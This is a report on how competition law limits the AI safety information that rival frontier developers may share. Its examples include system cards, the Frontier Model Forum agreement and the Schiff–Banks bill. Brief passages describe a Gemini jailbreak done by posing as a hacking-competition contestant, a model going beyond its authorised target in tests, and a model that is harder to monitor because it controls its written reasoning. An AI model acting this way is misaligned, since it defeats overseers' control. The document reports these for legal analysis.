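# Which AI Safety Information Is Competitively Sensitive

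## Safety exchanges between AI developers and why competition law applies to them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known in the United States are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, also known as xAI (Grok). They sell to many of the same customers and face many of the same dangers. A trick that gets one model to explain how to grow a pathogen may well work on another, and a criminal who loses an account at one company can open one at another. Developers therefore have good reason to warn each other. A safety exchange is any sharing of safety information between rival developers, directly or through a common body.

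Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits the competitively sensitive information that rivals may share. This is non-public information that would help a rival predict or match a company's prices, output, costs, customers or plans. Rivals may generally discuss safety, but safety information often includes some competitively sensitive information. If a developer warns a competitor that its unreleased model can break into well-defended computer networks, the warning also reveals how capable the model is and perhaps when it will go on sale.

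### Few sellers, and what one of them can learn

Developers compete first on what their models can do and on the price of subscriptions and of access for business software. They also compete on reliability, since a company that builds its product on a model needs it to stay online and behave predictably. Release dates matter because a lead can be short. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a company that takes longer to test a model and build in safeguards risks losing ground to those that do not. Developers also compete for staff. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites a Bloomberg report that Meta hired Ruoming Pang away from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million.

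Few companies develop these models. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that the research organisation RAND sees features of a natural monopoly (a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several) in the market for them, but that others dispute the concern about concentration. The number of sellers directly affects how much harm sharing information can do.

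Suppose, using invented figures, that developer B thinks there is an even chance that developer A will release a better model in June. If A does so and B has kept its old price, B will lose $40 million a month in sales. A price cut would cost B $15 million a month and keep all of those customers. Since keeping the old price has an expected cost of $20 million a month, B cuts its price. Now suppose that A tells B beforehand, on a call about safety, whether the model has passed its tests. If it has failed and will be months late, B keeps its old price. If it has passed, B cuts as before. B's customers would always get the lower price without the call, but with it they get that price only half the time, even though A asked for nothing and B made no promise.

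When a market has only four or five sellers, learning one fact about one rival can remove much of the pressure on a company to do better. The call would hardly matter if there were twenty sellers, because B would still have to worry about the other eighteen.

Shared information does not always hurt customers. If B had put the chance of a June release at one in four, its expected loss would have been only $10 million, and it would have kept the old price. News that A's model had passed would then have led it to cut the price. This possibility is a reason for courts to look at an exchange's effects before they condemn it.

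### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The main standing channel for safety exchanges is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that began work in July 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it reported that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks peculiar to frontier AI. The Forum had spent the previous year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to define the scope and set up legal protections. The scope is narrow. It centres on risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks, and at the outset only members could take part. The agreement has three categories:

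- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended working. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), adversarial inputs (inputs that someone has crafted to make a model misbehave) and data poisoning (tampering with the material on which a model trains).
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. Members may share information about possible attackers, their methods, and the technical traces by which a defender can recognise them.
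- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, or a model's capacity to act on its own.

The Forum still used these definitions in 2026 on its page *FMF Information Sharing*. They do not mention prices, release dates or computing power, but two of the categories are closely related to developers' business. A possible attacker may be a developer's paying customer, and a model that has become much better at finding software flaws has probably also become better at programming, a capability developers charge for.

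Only the broad outline of what members have shared through the channel is known. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members shared information of all three kinds, "from security vulnerabilities and jailbreak repositories to enhanced safety protocols". It also reports that the Forum used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends in biology or cybersecurity. The update gives no count of exchanges and no worked example. The Forum says the arrangement protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law, but no outside review supports this. Felstead remarked in 2025 that there were very few public details about how the sharing works, and the update added few.

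The Forum's membership is also limited. Just Security notes that SpaceXAI is not a member, nor is any startup or smaller company. No Chinese developer belongs. As of February 2026, the Forum planned to try voluntary sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier companies.

Some exchanges take place outside the Forum. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, though only on models already open to the public. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Spanish-language report from September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief Chris Lehane said that his company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Later that month the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed a voluntary accord at the White House.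 Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord brings Musk's xAI into these exchanges and creates more conversations in which talk about safety can turn into talk about business.

### The law in outline

In the United States, the most relevant rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Its key element is an agreement, so, as Felstead explains, a developer that decides by itself to delay a model is unlikely to violate it. Courts have also refused to find a violation when companies in a small market merely watch each other and adjust.

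Once a court finds an agreement, it usually applies one of two standards. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are normally per se illegal, which means the court condemns them without weighing their effects. Good motives are no defence. If two developers agreed not to sell their safest models below a certain price, they would be fixing prices even if they did it to fund safety research. Most other agreements come under the rule of reason, in which the court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Public safety is hard to count as a benefit under this test, because making the world safer does not in itself make a market more competitive.

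In a US antitrust case, an exchange of information can be evidence that companies secretly agreed on something else, such as prices. The agreement to exchange information can also be challenged in its own right, and courts then generally apply the rule of reason. In one current case, guests sued Atlantic City casino-hotels that had all fed figures into the same pricing software. A federal appeals court revived the case in July 2026. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the court found the guests had plausibly alleged an unlawful agreement based on the exchange of current, non-public prices and occupancy. The court also relied on claims that the hotels largely followed the software's recommendations. A different appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas a year earlier, so the law is still unsettled.

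European Union law requires less than American law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and also "concerted practices", a term for coordination that stops short of an agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the acting head of the European Commission's competition department took the view, on pricing algorithms, that the Commission need not prove a formal agreement, since a concerted practice or an exchange of information is enough. In the example of the call between A and B, an American plaintiff would have to show some understanding between them, even if only to keep each other informed. In Europe, the call followed by B's decision to leave its price unchanged might be enough.

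In the United States, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce civil antitrust law, but only the Department can prosecute crimes. State attorneys general can also sue, either under federal law on behalf of their residents or under their own states' laws. According to the FTC, businesses and individuals bring most antitrust suits, and a private plaintiff who wins can normally recover three times the loss. Informal reassurance from a federal official therefore gives a developer only limited protection.

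On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers brought a suit of this kind against the frontier developers Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege an unlawful pact to slow the development of AI and so reduce the value of what subscribers pay for, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Their evidence for a pact consists largely of public statements that the companies' leaders made on a single day. This evidence may prove weak, but the subscribers did not need a government agency's approval to sue.

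### Cautious lawyers and missing guidelines

The question became pressing in 2026 because the models had become more dangerous and the rules for discussing them less clear. Just Security reports that in-house lawyers consider the law too unclear to let technical researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly. It also reports that employees of leading developers often say off the record that this is a central reason there is not more cooperation. Lawyers need time to analyze each case because the answer depends heavily on the facts, so a busy researcher may never ask for permission.

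Off-the-record remarks are weak evidence, and the article has the same authors as an earlier legislative proposal to relax the law. Public testimony from Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, is stronger evidence. He said members had taken a "fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs to give it similar abilities. They had not discussed how to counter it. If lawyers hold back the members of a body that exists for safety exchanges, they probably also hold back researchers without such a body to support them.

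It is harder to say how much of the silence is due to antitrust law. Just Security itself acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may play a part. In September 2026 Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. According to Perfil, he added that none had asked. If the law were the only obstacle, one might expect companies to take up that offer, or to have sought a meeting sooner.

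The lawyers have also lost their main reference, the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the Justice Department and the FTC published in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024. In February 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into a replacement, with comments due by 24 April. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still in progress. In September Woodward said that the administration was considering whether to update separate guidance, from 2014, on sharing information about cyberattacks. The 2000 guidelines still seem to have no replacement. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, several antitrust experts were still asking the agencies for guidance on AI safety cooperation, though most of them saw no need for an exemption.

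New guidelines would help less than the companies may hope. They would describe how the two agencies intend to use their discretion. A court might find them persuasive, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out, but they would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. The old guidelines offered little protection to an industry like this. Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* describes their "safety zone", under which the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration if its participants together held no more than 20 percent of any market it affected. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would almost certainly exceed that share together, however one defined the market for frontier models.

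## The properties that make information competitively sensitive

The European Union, unlike the United States, has current guidelines on what competitors may tell each other. The European Commission's Horizontal Guidelines, revised in 2023, cover cooperation between rivals and include a chapter on information exchange. The Commission considers information commercially sensitive if a company in a properly competitive market would need to protect it to keep or improve its position. Sharing such information can break the law if doing so makes rivals less uncertain about the market and is therefore likely to influence their strategy.

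According to the European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a note for a meeting of competition officials, the EU's Court of Justice gave a broader definition in 2024. The Court defined strategic information as any data that companies do not already know and that would probably make them less uncertain about each other's future conduct on a matter on which they compete. Whether a piece of safety information is strategic therefore depends on what a rival would learn from it, and whether this would help the rival set a price, time a release or plan an investment.

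Whether information is competitively sensitive depends on several properties at once, and according to the EU note, no level of detail is harmless in every market. Suppose, for example, that developer A warns developer B that A's next model, due in June, broke into eight of the ten computer networks A tested it on.

### Subject matter, plans and age

The most important property is what the information is about. The Commission generally treats prices as sensitive, along with costs, capacity, production, quantities, market shares, customers, plans to enter or leave a market, and other important parts of a company's strategy. Several of these have counterparts in safety work. Computing power is an AI developer's capacity, a person who abuses a model may be a customer, and money spent on testing is a cost.

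The Commission also lists subjects that are generally not sensitive, including the general state of an industry, regulation, and non-confidential technical issues such as standards or "health and safety matters". This exception does not cover all AI safety information, because the technical issues must be non-confidential and concern the industry in general. Similarly, the Commission lets competitors discuss how well a type of machine does its job, but not one company's plans to adopt it. By the same reasoning, developers could discuss how well a type of classifier (a program that screens requests) catches questions about pathogens, but A should not tell B when it will install one.

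Information about the future is more sensitive than information about the past. The Commission lists exchanges that it or the courts have treated as restrictions of competition "by object", which means an authority does not have to prove that they harmed competition. The list includes current and future prices, production capacity and commercial strategy, and forecasts of demand and sales. It also includes future product characteristics that matter to consumers, an item the EU note traces to a 2021 decision on car emissions.

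Future product characteristics matter most for frontier AI, because they include what an unreleased model can do. B can use the score of eight out of ten in A's warning to judge roughly how strong A's next product will be, and the June date to judge when it will have to compete with that product. If A instead described how the model broke in and how to defend against it, B could protect its own systems and would learn much less about A's plans. The Commission considers an exchange's objectives and context as well as its content, so a genuine safety purpose counts in A's favour but is not decisive.

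Old information is usually safer to share. The Commission suggests that data may count as historical once its age is several times the length of the industry's usual pricing cycle or contract. In two older cases, about tractors and steel, it treated individual companies' data as historical after one year. This is not a fixed rule, and in 2019 an EU court found that the results of past auctions were still highly relevant to competitors.

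How long an AI developer's information stays sensitive depends on what it describes. A test score for a model that the developer has since replaced twice is of little use in predicting the next launch. A series of such scores is more useful, because it shows how fast the developer is improving. A contract for computing power may run for years, so a figure from one can stay sensitive long after the developer has replaced the models it had when it signed.

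### Detail, identity and what is already public

Information is more useful to a competitor if it is detailed and identifies the company it came from. In the Commission's closest example to an AI safety exchange, an EU regulation may allow companies to share data to avoid repeating tests on animals. The companies must still withhold technical information the regulation doesn't require and anything that reveals their market strategy. Where possible, they should share ranges or combined figures, and they can have an independent trustee collect the data.

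A could follow this advice by telling B that its model succeeded on more than half of the networks, or only that it had passed a danger threshold that both companies use. Either statement would reveal less than the exact score but would still show that A has a strong new model. Giving less detail therefore cannot fully protect information about a sensitive subject.

The Commission also thinks raw data may be less sensitive than processed data, especially if each company analyses it in its own way. With AI models, the raw data will often be more sensitive, because the raw log of an attack may contain a customer's prompts and pages of the model's output, whereas a short summary need not contain either.

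Information that a company has published for legitimate reasons is usually not sensitive. To count as public, it must be readily accessible to both competitors and customers. Information does not qualify if collecting it takes so much work or money that most companies would not bother. For AI models, the public record consists largely of system cards (the reports that developers publish with their models), threat reports and legally required disclosures.

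A private exchange can still raise competition concerns when its subject is already public. It may be more detailed or more frequent than the published information, or one company may add comments that hint at how the others should respond. For example, if company A has published its score, repeating it to company B gives B no new information, but if A adds on the phone that everyone should take longer over testing, B learns what A wants it to do.

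Publishing everything would not remove the risk, since companies can use public statements to signal to each other. The Commission advises them not to announce strategic steps that depend on what competitors do. A developer that publicly said it would delay its next model if its rivals delayed theirs would come close to going against this advice. According to the EU note, the Commission's competition department is investigating exchanges through public channels, including press releases and companies' calls with investors.

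### Frequency and the shape of the market

Frequent exchanges help competitors understand each other and notice when one departs from a common approach. What counts as frequent depends on the market. A quarterly exchange is infrequent among petrol stations that change their prices several times a day, but may be frequent among companies that change theirs a few times a year. The Court of Justice held in 2009 that even one meeting can be enough for a violation.

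A company can also break competition law just by receiving sensitive information from a competitor. EU law presumes that the company will take account of the information if it stays in the market. To avoid this presumption, the company must say clearly that it does not want the information, or report the disclosure to the authorities.

Exchanges between frontier developers are riskier because the developers are few and their market is hard to enter. Other features of the market lower the risk. Competing models differ and a developer's lead can be short, and the Commission considers coordination less likely where demand is volatile, where some companies are growing fast, and where products differ from one another.

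This instability would make it hard for developers to keep up a secret price agreement for years. It does less to reduce the risk from a single call, because B could use one fact about one launch however turbulent the market was.

Excluding competitors from an exchange can also harm competition, because they may be unable to keep up with those who take part. The Commission cites a 2022 decision about Insurance Ireland, where companies holding 98 percent of the relevant market shared a database that helped them detect fraudulent claims. Information about people who abuse AI models is very similar, so a developer outside the Frontier Model Forum might object to an exchange even if the Forum's members shared nothing about prices or plans.

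### How much an average hides

Sharing only an average is a common way to conceal who supplied a figure, but it works badly when there are few companies. Suppose three developers tell a neutral body that they use 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 chips for safety testing, and the body sends back only the average, 20,000. The developer with 10,000 chips can multiply the average by three and subtract its own figure to learn that its two rivals use 50,000 between them.

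A developer that knows two competitors' figures add up to 50 does not yet know each one's figure. But if it has read in the press that neither figure is above 30, it can work out that each is at least 20. When only two developers report, each can calculate the other's figure from the average. A developer that reported 10 and receives an average of 20 knows that the other reported 30.

The general rule is simple. If *n* companies take part, the average is *m* and a company's own figure is *x*, then its rivals' figures add up to *nm* − *x*. More companies make it harder to divide up this remainder, but there are other ways to do it:

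- If two of the three developers compare their figures, they can work out the third. The total of 60, less 10 and 20, leaves 30.
- If a fourth developer joins and the average rises from 20 to 25, the total rises from 60 to 100. If the others have not changed their figures, the newcomer has 40.
- If six companies take part and one is far larger than the rest, the total mostly describes that one. Suppose that the total is 100 and everybody knows that the five smaller companies have about 5 each. The largest must have about 75.

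Many safety results are yes-or-no answers, which are even harder to hide. If the neutral body reports that two of the three developers' models failed a test, the developer whose model passed knows that both of its rivals failed. If it reports that all three failed, everyone who reads the report knows each developer's result.

The Commission accepts that combined figures are unlikely to harm competition unless they come from a fairly small number of companies with a large share of the market, as figures from the frontier developers would. The Commission adds that members of a very tight and stable group of sellers may be able to enforce a secret agreement to keep prices up without knowing who supplied which figure. A fall in the average shows that someone has broken the agreement, and all of them can retaliate.

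When there are only a handful of developers, leaving out a commercial figure is safer than reporting an average. A warning that at least one developer has seen a new attack, with a description of how it works, gives the others what they need to defend themselves. The number of chips or customers involved would usually add little.

### The American statement on cyberattacks

In April 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission issued a policy statement on sharing information about cyberattacks, a type of exchange close to AI safety. The Justice Department's press release, *Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission Issue Antitrust Policy Statement*, described this information as typically technical and limited in type, unlike competitively sensitive information such as current or future prices, output and business plans. Bill Baer, then head of the department's antitrust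 division, also ruled out sharing cost data and recent prices, according to Nextgov's *Justice, FTC offer new encouragement for information sharing* (2014).

Cooley's *FTC and DOJ*, a law firm's summary, lists information that companies can share, including incident reports, security alerts, threat signatures (the characteristics by which an automated system can recognise a particular threat), and indicators of an attack such as web addresses, computer code and the sender's e-mail address. Many AI warnings have the same form. A prompt that gets round a model's safeguards is much like malicious code, and a rival can block it without learning anything about its competitor's sales.

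The comparison with ordinary cybersecurity fails when the danger comes from the developer's own product. A bank that reports an attack is describing the attacker, whereas developer A is describing a product it plans to sell when it reports that its unreleased model can break into networks. Mondaq similarly says that the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle how antitrust law treats coordination on models' capabilities, the pace of development or release dates.

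In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the electricity industry, asked the Justice Department whether it could run an exchange of information about cyberattacks, including attacks in progress. The Department replied by letter that it did not intend to take action against the plan, on the conditions that participants would discuss only physical and cyber security and would not discuss prices, purchasing or future product innovation.

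Constant, real-time exchange was therefore acceptable when the subject was harmless. Frequent exchange makes sharing sensitive information more dangerous, but it does not make technical information sensitive. However, the ban on discussing future product innovation would probably have covered A's warning about its June model.

### Three lists that Congress has written or considered

Two laws give companies some protection from antitrust law when they cooperate for particular purposes, and one bill would do the same. Each excludes certain information from that protection. An exchange that falls outside the protection is judged under ordinary antitrust law, usually the rule of reason, and is not automatically illegal.

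The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research and production ventures more lenient treatment. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts exchanges that help prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat, as the National Law Review explains. In July 2026, Senators Schiff and Banks proposed a similar exemption for AI in their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. The table shows which kinds of information each act excludes from its protection.

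| Kind of information | Research and Production Act | 2015 cybersecurity Act | Schiff–Banks bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Yes, unless the venture reasonably requires it | Yes | Yes |
| Costs | Yes, unless the venture reasonably requires it | Yes | Yes |
| Sales and profitability | Yes, unless the venture reasonably requires it | No | No |
| Marketing and distribution | Yes, unless the venture reasonably requires it | No | No |
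| Customer lists | No | Yes | No |
| Future competitive planning | No | Yes | No |

Prices and costs are the only subjects on all three lists. The older law lets companies share them in some cases. For example, two developers that ran a joint research project on safeguards could tell each other what they spent on it if they needed the figures to divide the bill. The 2015 Act and the Schiff–Banks bill have no such exception.

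None of the lists mentions production capacity or the characteristics of future products, though the European Commission treats both as sensitive. "Future competitive planning" would probably cover a planned data centre or an unreleased model, but that phrase appears only in the 2015 Act.

According to the U.S. Code, the Act does not permit "exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists, or information regarding future competitive planning". The bill repeats the Act's language almost exactly, including its references to price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolising and boycotts, but leaves out customer lists and future competitive planning.

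The bill's aims suggest a reason for the omission, though neither the bill nor its sponsors' summary explains it. The summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, presents distillation by Chinese companies as the main threat. In its leading example, according to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. A developer that warns others about such a campaign may have to send them a list of accounts, and if sued, it would not want to argue in court about whether this was a customer list. The bill also lets companies agree to delay a model, which would be hard to do without discussing their future plans.

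This explanation is an inference. If Congress passed the bill, a court comparing the two texts might well conclude that legislators dropped the words on purpose. That would not give developers a right to swap complete customer lists or product plans, because the exchange would still have to meet the bill's other conditions.

### The conditions in the Schiff–Banks bill

A bill from Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about certain AI security risks. It would also protect agreements between companies to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI in order to reduce those risks.

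The bill's definition of a risk covers theft or distillation by foreign adversaries, help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer properly oversee or shut down. It also covers unauthorised access to models and AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers. A complaint about a chatbot's bias or bad advice would normally fall outside the definition.

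Companies must exchange information in good faith and exclusively for security, although an insubstantial part of the exchange may serve other purposes. A company that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls that limit other uses. In the example, B could not rely on the exemption if its security team passed the June date to the people who set its prices.

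The exemption is an affirmative defence, so the company has to raise it and prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and only for the purpose the bill allows. A subscriber or a state could still sue, and the developer might have to produce internal messages to show why it made a call. For a cautious in-house lawyer, this is much weaker protection than a rule that certain exchanges are always legal.

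The bill requires companies to send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division before they jointly delay or limit a model. The notice must describe the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, and would stay confidential. The bill requires no notice before an ordinary exchange of information, so officials might never learn of one. It also excludes price and cost information from its protection for information exchanges, but not from its separate protection for joint delays. Companies that discussed costs while planning a delay would still have to prove that their purpose was security.

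The Attorney General could also seek a court order to stop conduct that violates antitrust law if the companies failed to prove their defence. Even companies with a genuine security purpose could face such an order despite the exemption if the government showed that their conduct was reasonably likely to increase the bill's listed risks overall. A joint delay that let a less careful foreign developer take the lead might be an example.

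### Where the proposals and the 2015 Act stand

*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which the Ohio Republican Latta (2026) offered a month before the Senate bill, would add similar text to the annual defence bill. It has the same clause on price and cost information and also omits customer lists and future plans. Companies would have to notify the Federal Trade Commission as well as the Attorney General before a coordinated delay. Latta's wording on delays is narrower, because it protects exchanges of information to coordinate strategies, whereas Schiff and Banks would expressly protect the agreements themselves.

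Neither proposal seems to have become law by September 2026, when officials were still arguing about whether AI companies needed an exemption. Mondaq quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Supporters of the bill include Google and the advocacy group Encode AI. Schiff's office points to the same legal uncertainty that makes companies' lawyers cautious.

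The 2015 Act was due to lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renewed it. A lapse would end the exemption for sharing information about cyber threats, including those that involve AI models. Companies would still have the 2014 statement, but it is only guidance. Both AI proposals take their definitions of "antitrust laws" and "non-Federal entity" from the 2015 Act, so Congress might have to rewrite those definitions if it let the Act expire.

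## What system cards, threat reports and disclosure laws already make public

To judge what a private warning would give away, a developer's lawyer has to compare it with what the developer has already published, which is extensive and changes quickly. Developers usually publish a model's system card on the day they release the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, and its card for Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Six days later Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5, which also has a card. A test result that rivals didn't know in August may therefore be public by October.

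### Two system cards from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 begins with the company's decisions about danger thresholds. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, a level at which it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It decided that the model does not reach CB-2, which concerns new weapons. Anthropic (2026) gives some of the reasons on its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its cards. The model struggled to produce original ideas, and it sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts.

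The hub also makes public how far Anthropic thinks it is from automating its own research, which is among the facts that would most interest a rival. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 percent on a test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. The company thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score 85 percent.

Some of what Anthropic publishes is unflattering. In its tests of models as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic also says it has chosen a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while it works to stop its filters from blocking harmless requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity tasks go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Any competitor that sells to security firms can guess from this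 which of Anthropic's customers are unhappy.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, contains the same kinds of information. Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Its resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside material, such as web pages, is 99.79 percent, up from 96.23 percent. In its launch post, OpenAI reports a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also admits Astra has become harder to monitor because it is better at controlling the reasoning it writes down.

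Both companies disclose much less about the resources behind these results.

| | Anthropic's summary of Opus 5.5 | Opening sections of the GPT-6 Astra card |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation scores | Many, including poor ones | Many, mostly compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Threshold decisions | CB-1 reached; CB-2 and the AI-research threshold not reached | Critical level reached for cybersecurity |
| Safeguards | General description | General description, including internal security |
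| Computing power | No figure | No figure |
| Training dates | None | None |
| Cost of safety work | No figure | "Significant compute cost" for monitoring |
| Safety staffing | No figure | No figure, though staff can stop a suspicious job |

Published cost figures can be easy to misread. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims that the model costs 40 percent less to run than Opus 5. The figure apparently refers to what customers pay, and Anthropic's own costs may have fallen by more or by less.

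A developer may also publish a detail for one model and omit it for the next. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, the hub lists the three cloud companies that supplied its computing power and gives a knowledge cutoff of May 2026. A rival can work out that Opus 5 went on sale about two months after the date of its newest training data. The hub's entry for Opus 5.5 contains neither detail, so a lawyer has to check the record for the specific model.

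Developers sometimes publish information about models they have not released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on how it covers such models and what it redacts, and it identifies one system only as "Model 2". If that system was unreleased, as the label suggests, Anthropic has disclosed its existence without giving its name or launch date.

### Threat reports

Developers also publish threat reports, which openly describe people who have misused their models but include little about ordinary customers.

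In its October 2025 report, OpenAI described groups of banned ChatGPT accounts by the users' language, apparent location and requests. It gave some operations names, such as "Stop News" for a Russian influence campaign. In November 2025, Google named groups that security researchers already followed, including Iran's APT42. It also explained how an attacker linked to China got around the safeguards on its Gemini model by posing as a contestant in a hacking competition.

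In its report of the same month, Anthropic described a single spying campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, which Anthropic identified only by type, such as technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

A competitor can learn from threat reports what misuse to look for, but the reports mostly leave out the account data it would need to find the same people among its own users.

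### What the laws require

OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards before any law required it, but some disclosure is now compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and legislators have amended it to follow California's law closely. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how developers of the most capable models can comply.

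| | Developers must publish | Only the government receives | Developers may keep out of the public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its catastrophic-risk assessments | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days; regular summaries of the risks from internal use | Trade secrets, and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
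| RAISE Act | Similar documents | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | Similar material |
| EU AI Act | A summary of the content used for training | Serious incidents; technical documents on request, including computing power and training time | Trade secrets, by keeping the summary general |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of the safety framework and model report, where these help to assess or reduce serious risks | The full framework and model report | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |

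A developer that redacts a document under SB 53 must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, so competitors can see roughly where the secrets are. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

The right to redact does not determine what a developer may tell a competitor. A developer can waive its trade-secret protection against a competitor, but competition law protects both companies' customers, so the developer cannot waive it, even if it doesn't mind the competitor knowing its launch date.

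Reporting something to a government does not make it public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes between incident reporting, which normally goes one way from a company to an authority, and sharing, which goes in several directions. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 calculations in training, which can be months before the model goes on sale. Sending the same notice to a competitor would reveal a training run the public didn't know about.

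The Forum also points out that many near misses and early warning signs will not be serious enough to require a report, and it considers voluntary sharing the better channel for them. These events may appear in neither the public record nor the government's files, so a private exchange about them can contain much new information.

### When information counts as public

The European Commission treats information as public only if it is readily accessible. The leading case on information that people could find only with effort is *Tate & Lyle v Commission* (2001). British Sugar had told competitors its prices at meetings, and the companies argued that the competitors could have learned the same prices from customers. An EU court rejected the argument because the meetings had let competitors learn the prices more simply, quickly and directly than they could have in the market.

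By this reasoning, a table that A compiles from a dozen system cards is public, because anyone could make it in an afternoon. But if A tells B how often A's safeguards fail against 50,000 different attacks, that information is not public, even though anyone can buy access to A's model. B could have run the attacks itself, but that would have taken money and skilled staff, and few of A's customers could have done it at all.

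American courts ask a similar question when they weigh the effects of an information exchange. In *Todd v. Exxon*, also from 2001, a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against oil companies that had shared salary information with each other. The court counted it against the companies that they had not given the information to their employees, who could have used it to bargain for better pay. An AI developer's customers are in much the same position when only its rivals know its plans.

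### The same score two months early

Suppose developer A launches a new model and reports in the system card that the model broke into eight of ten test networks. Developer B learns this when everyone else does. A customer choosing between the two companies can also use the score, perhaps to ask B for a lower price.

Now suppose that A sends B the score on 3 April, with no name or launch date attached. B has noticed that A's last four models went on sale between five and nine weeks after their final hacking tests, so it can work out that the new one will probably arrive between 8 May and 5 June. B spends April persuading large customers to sign year-long contracts. Those customers might have waited if they had known that a stronger model was close.

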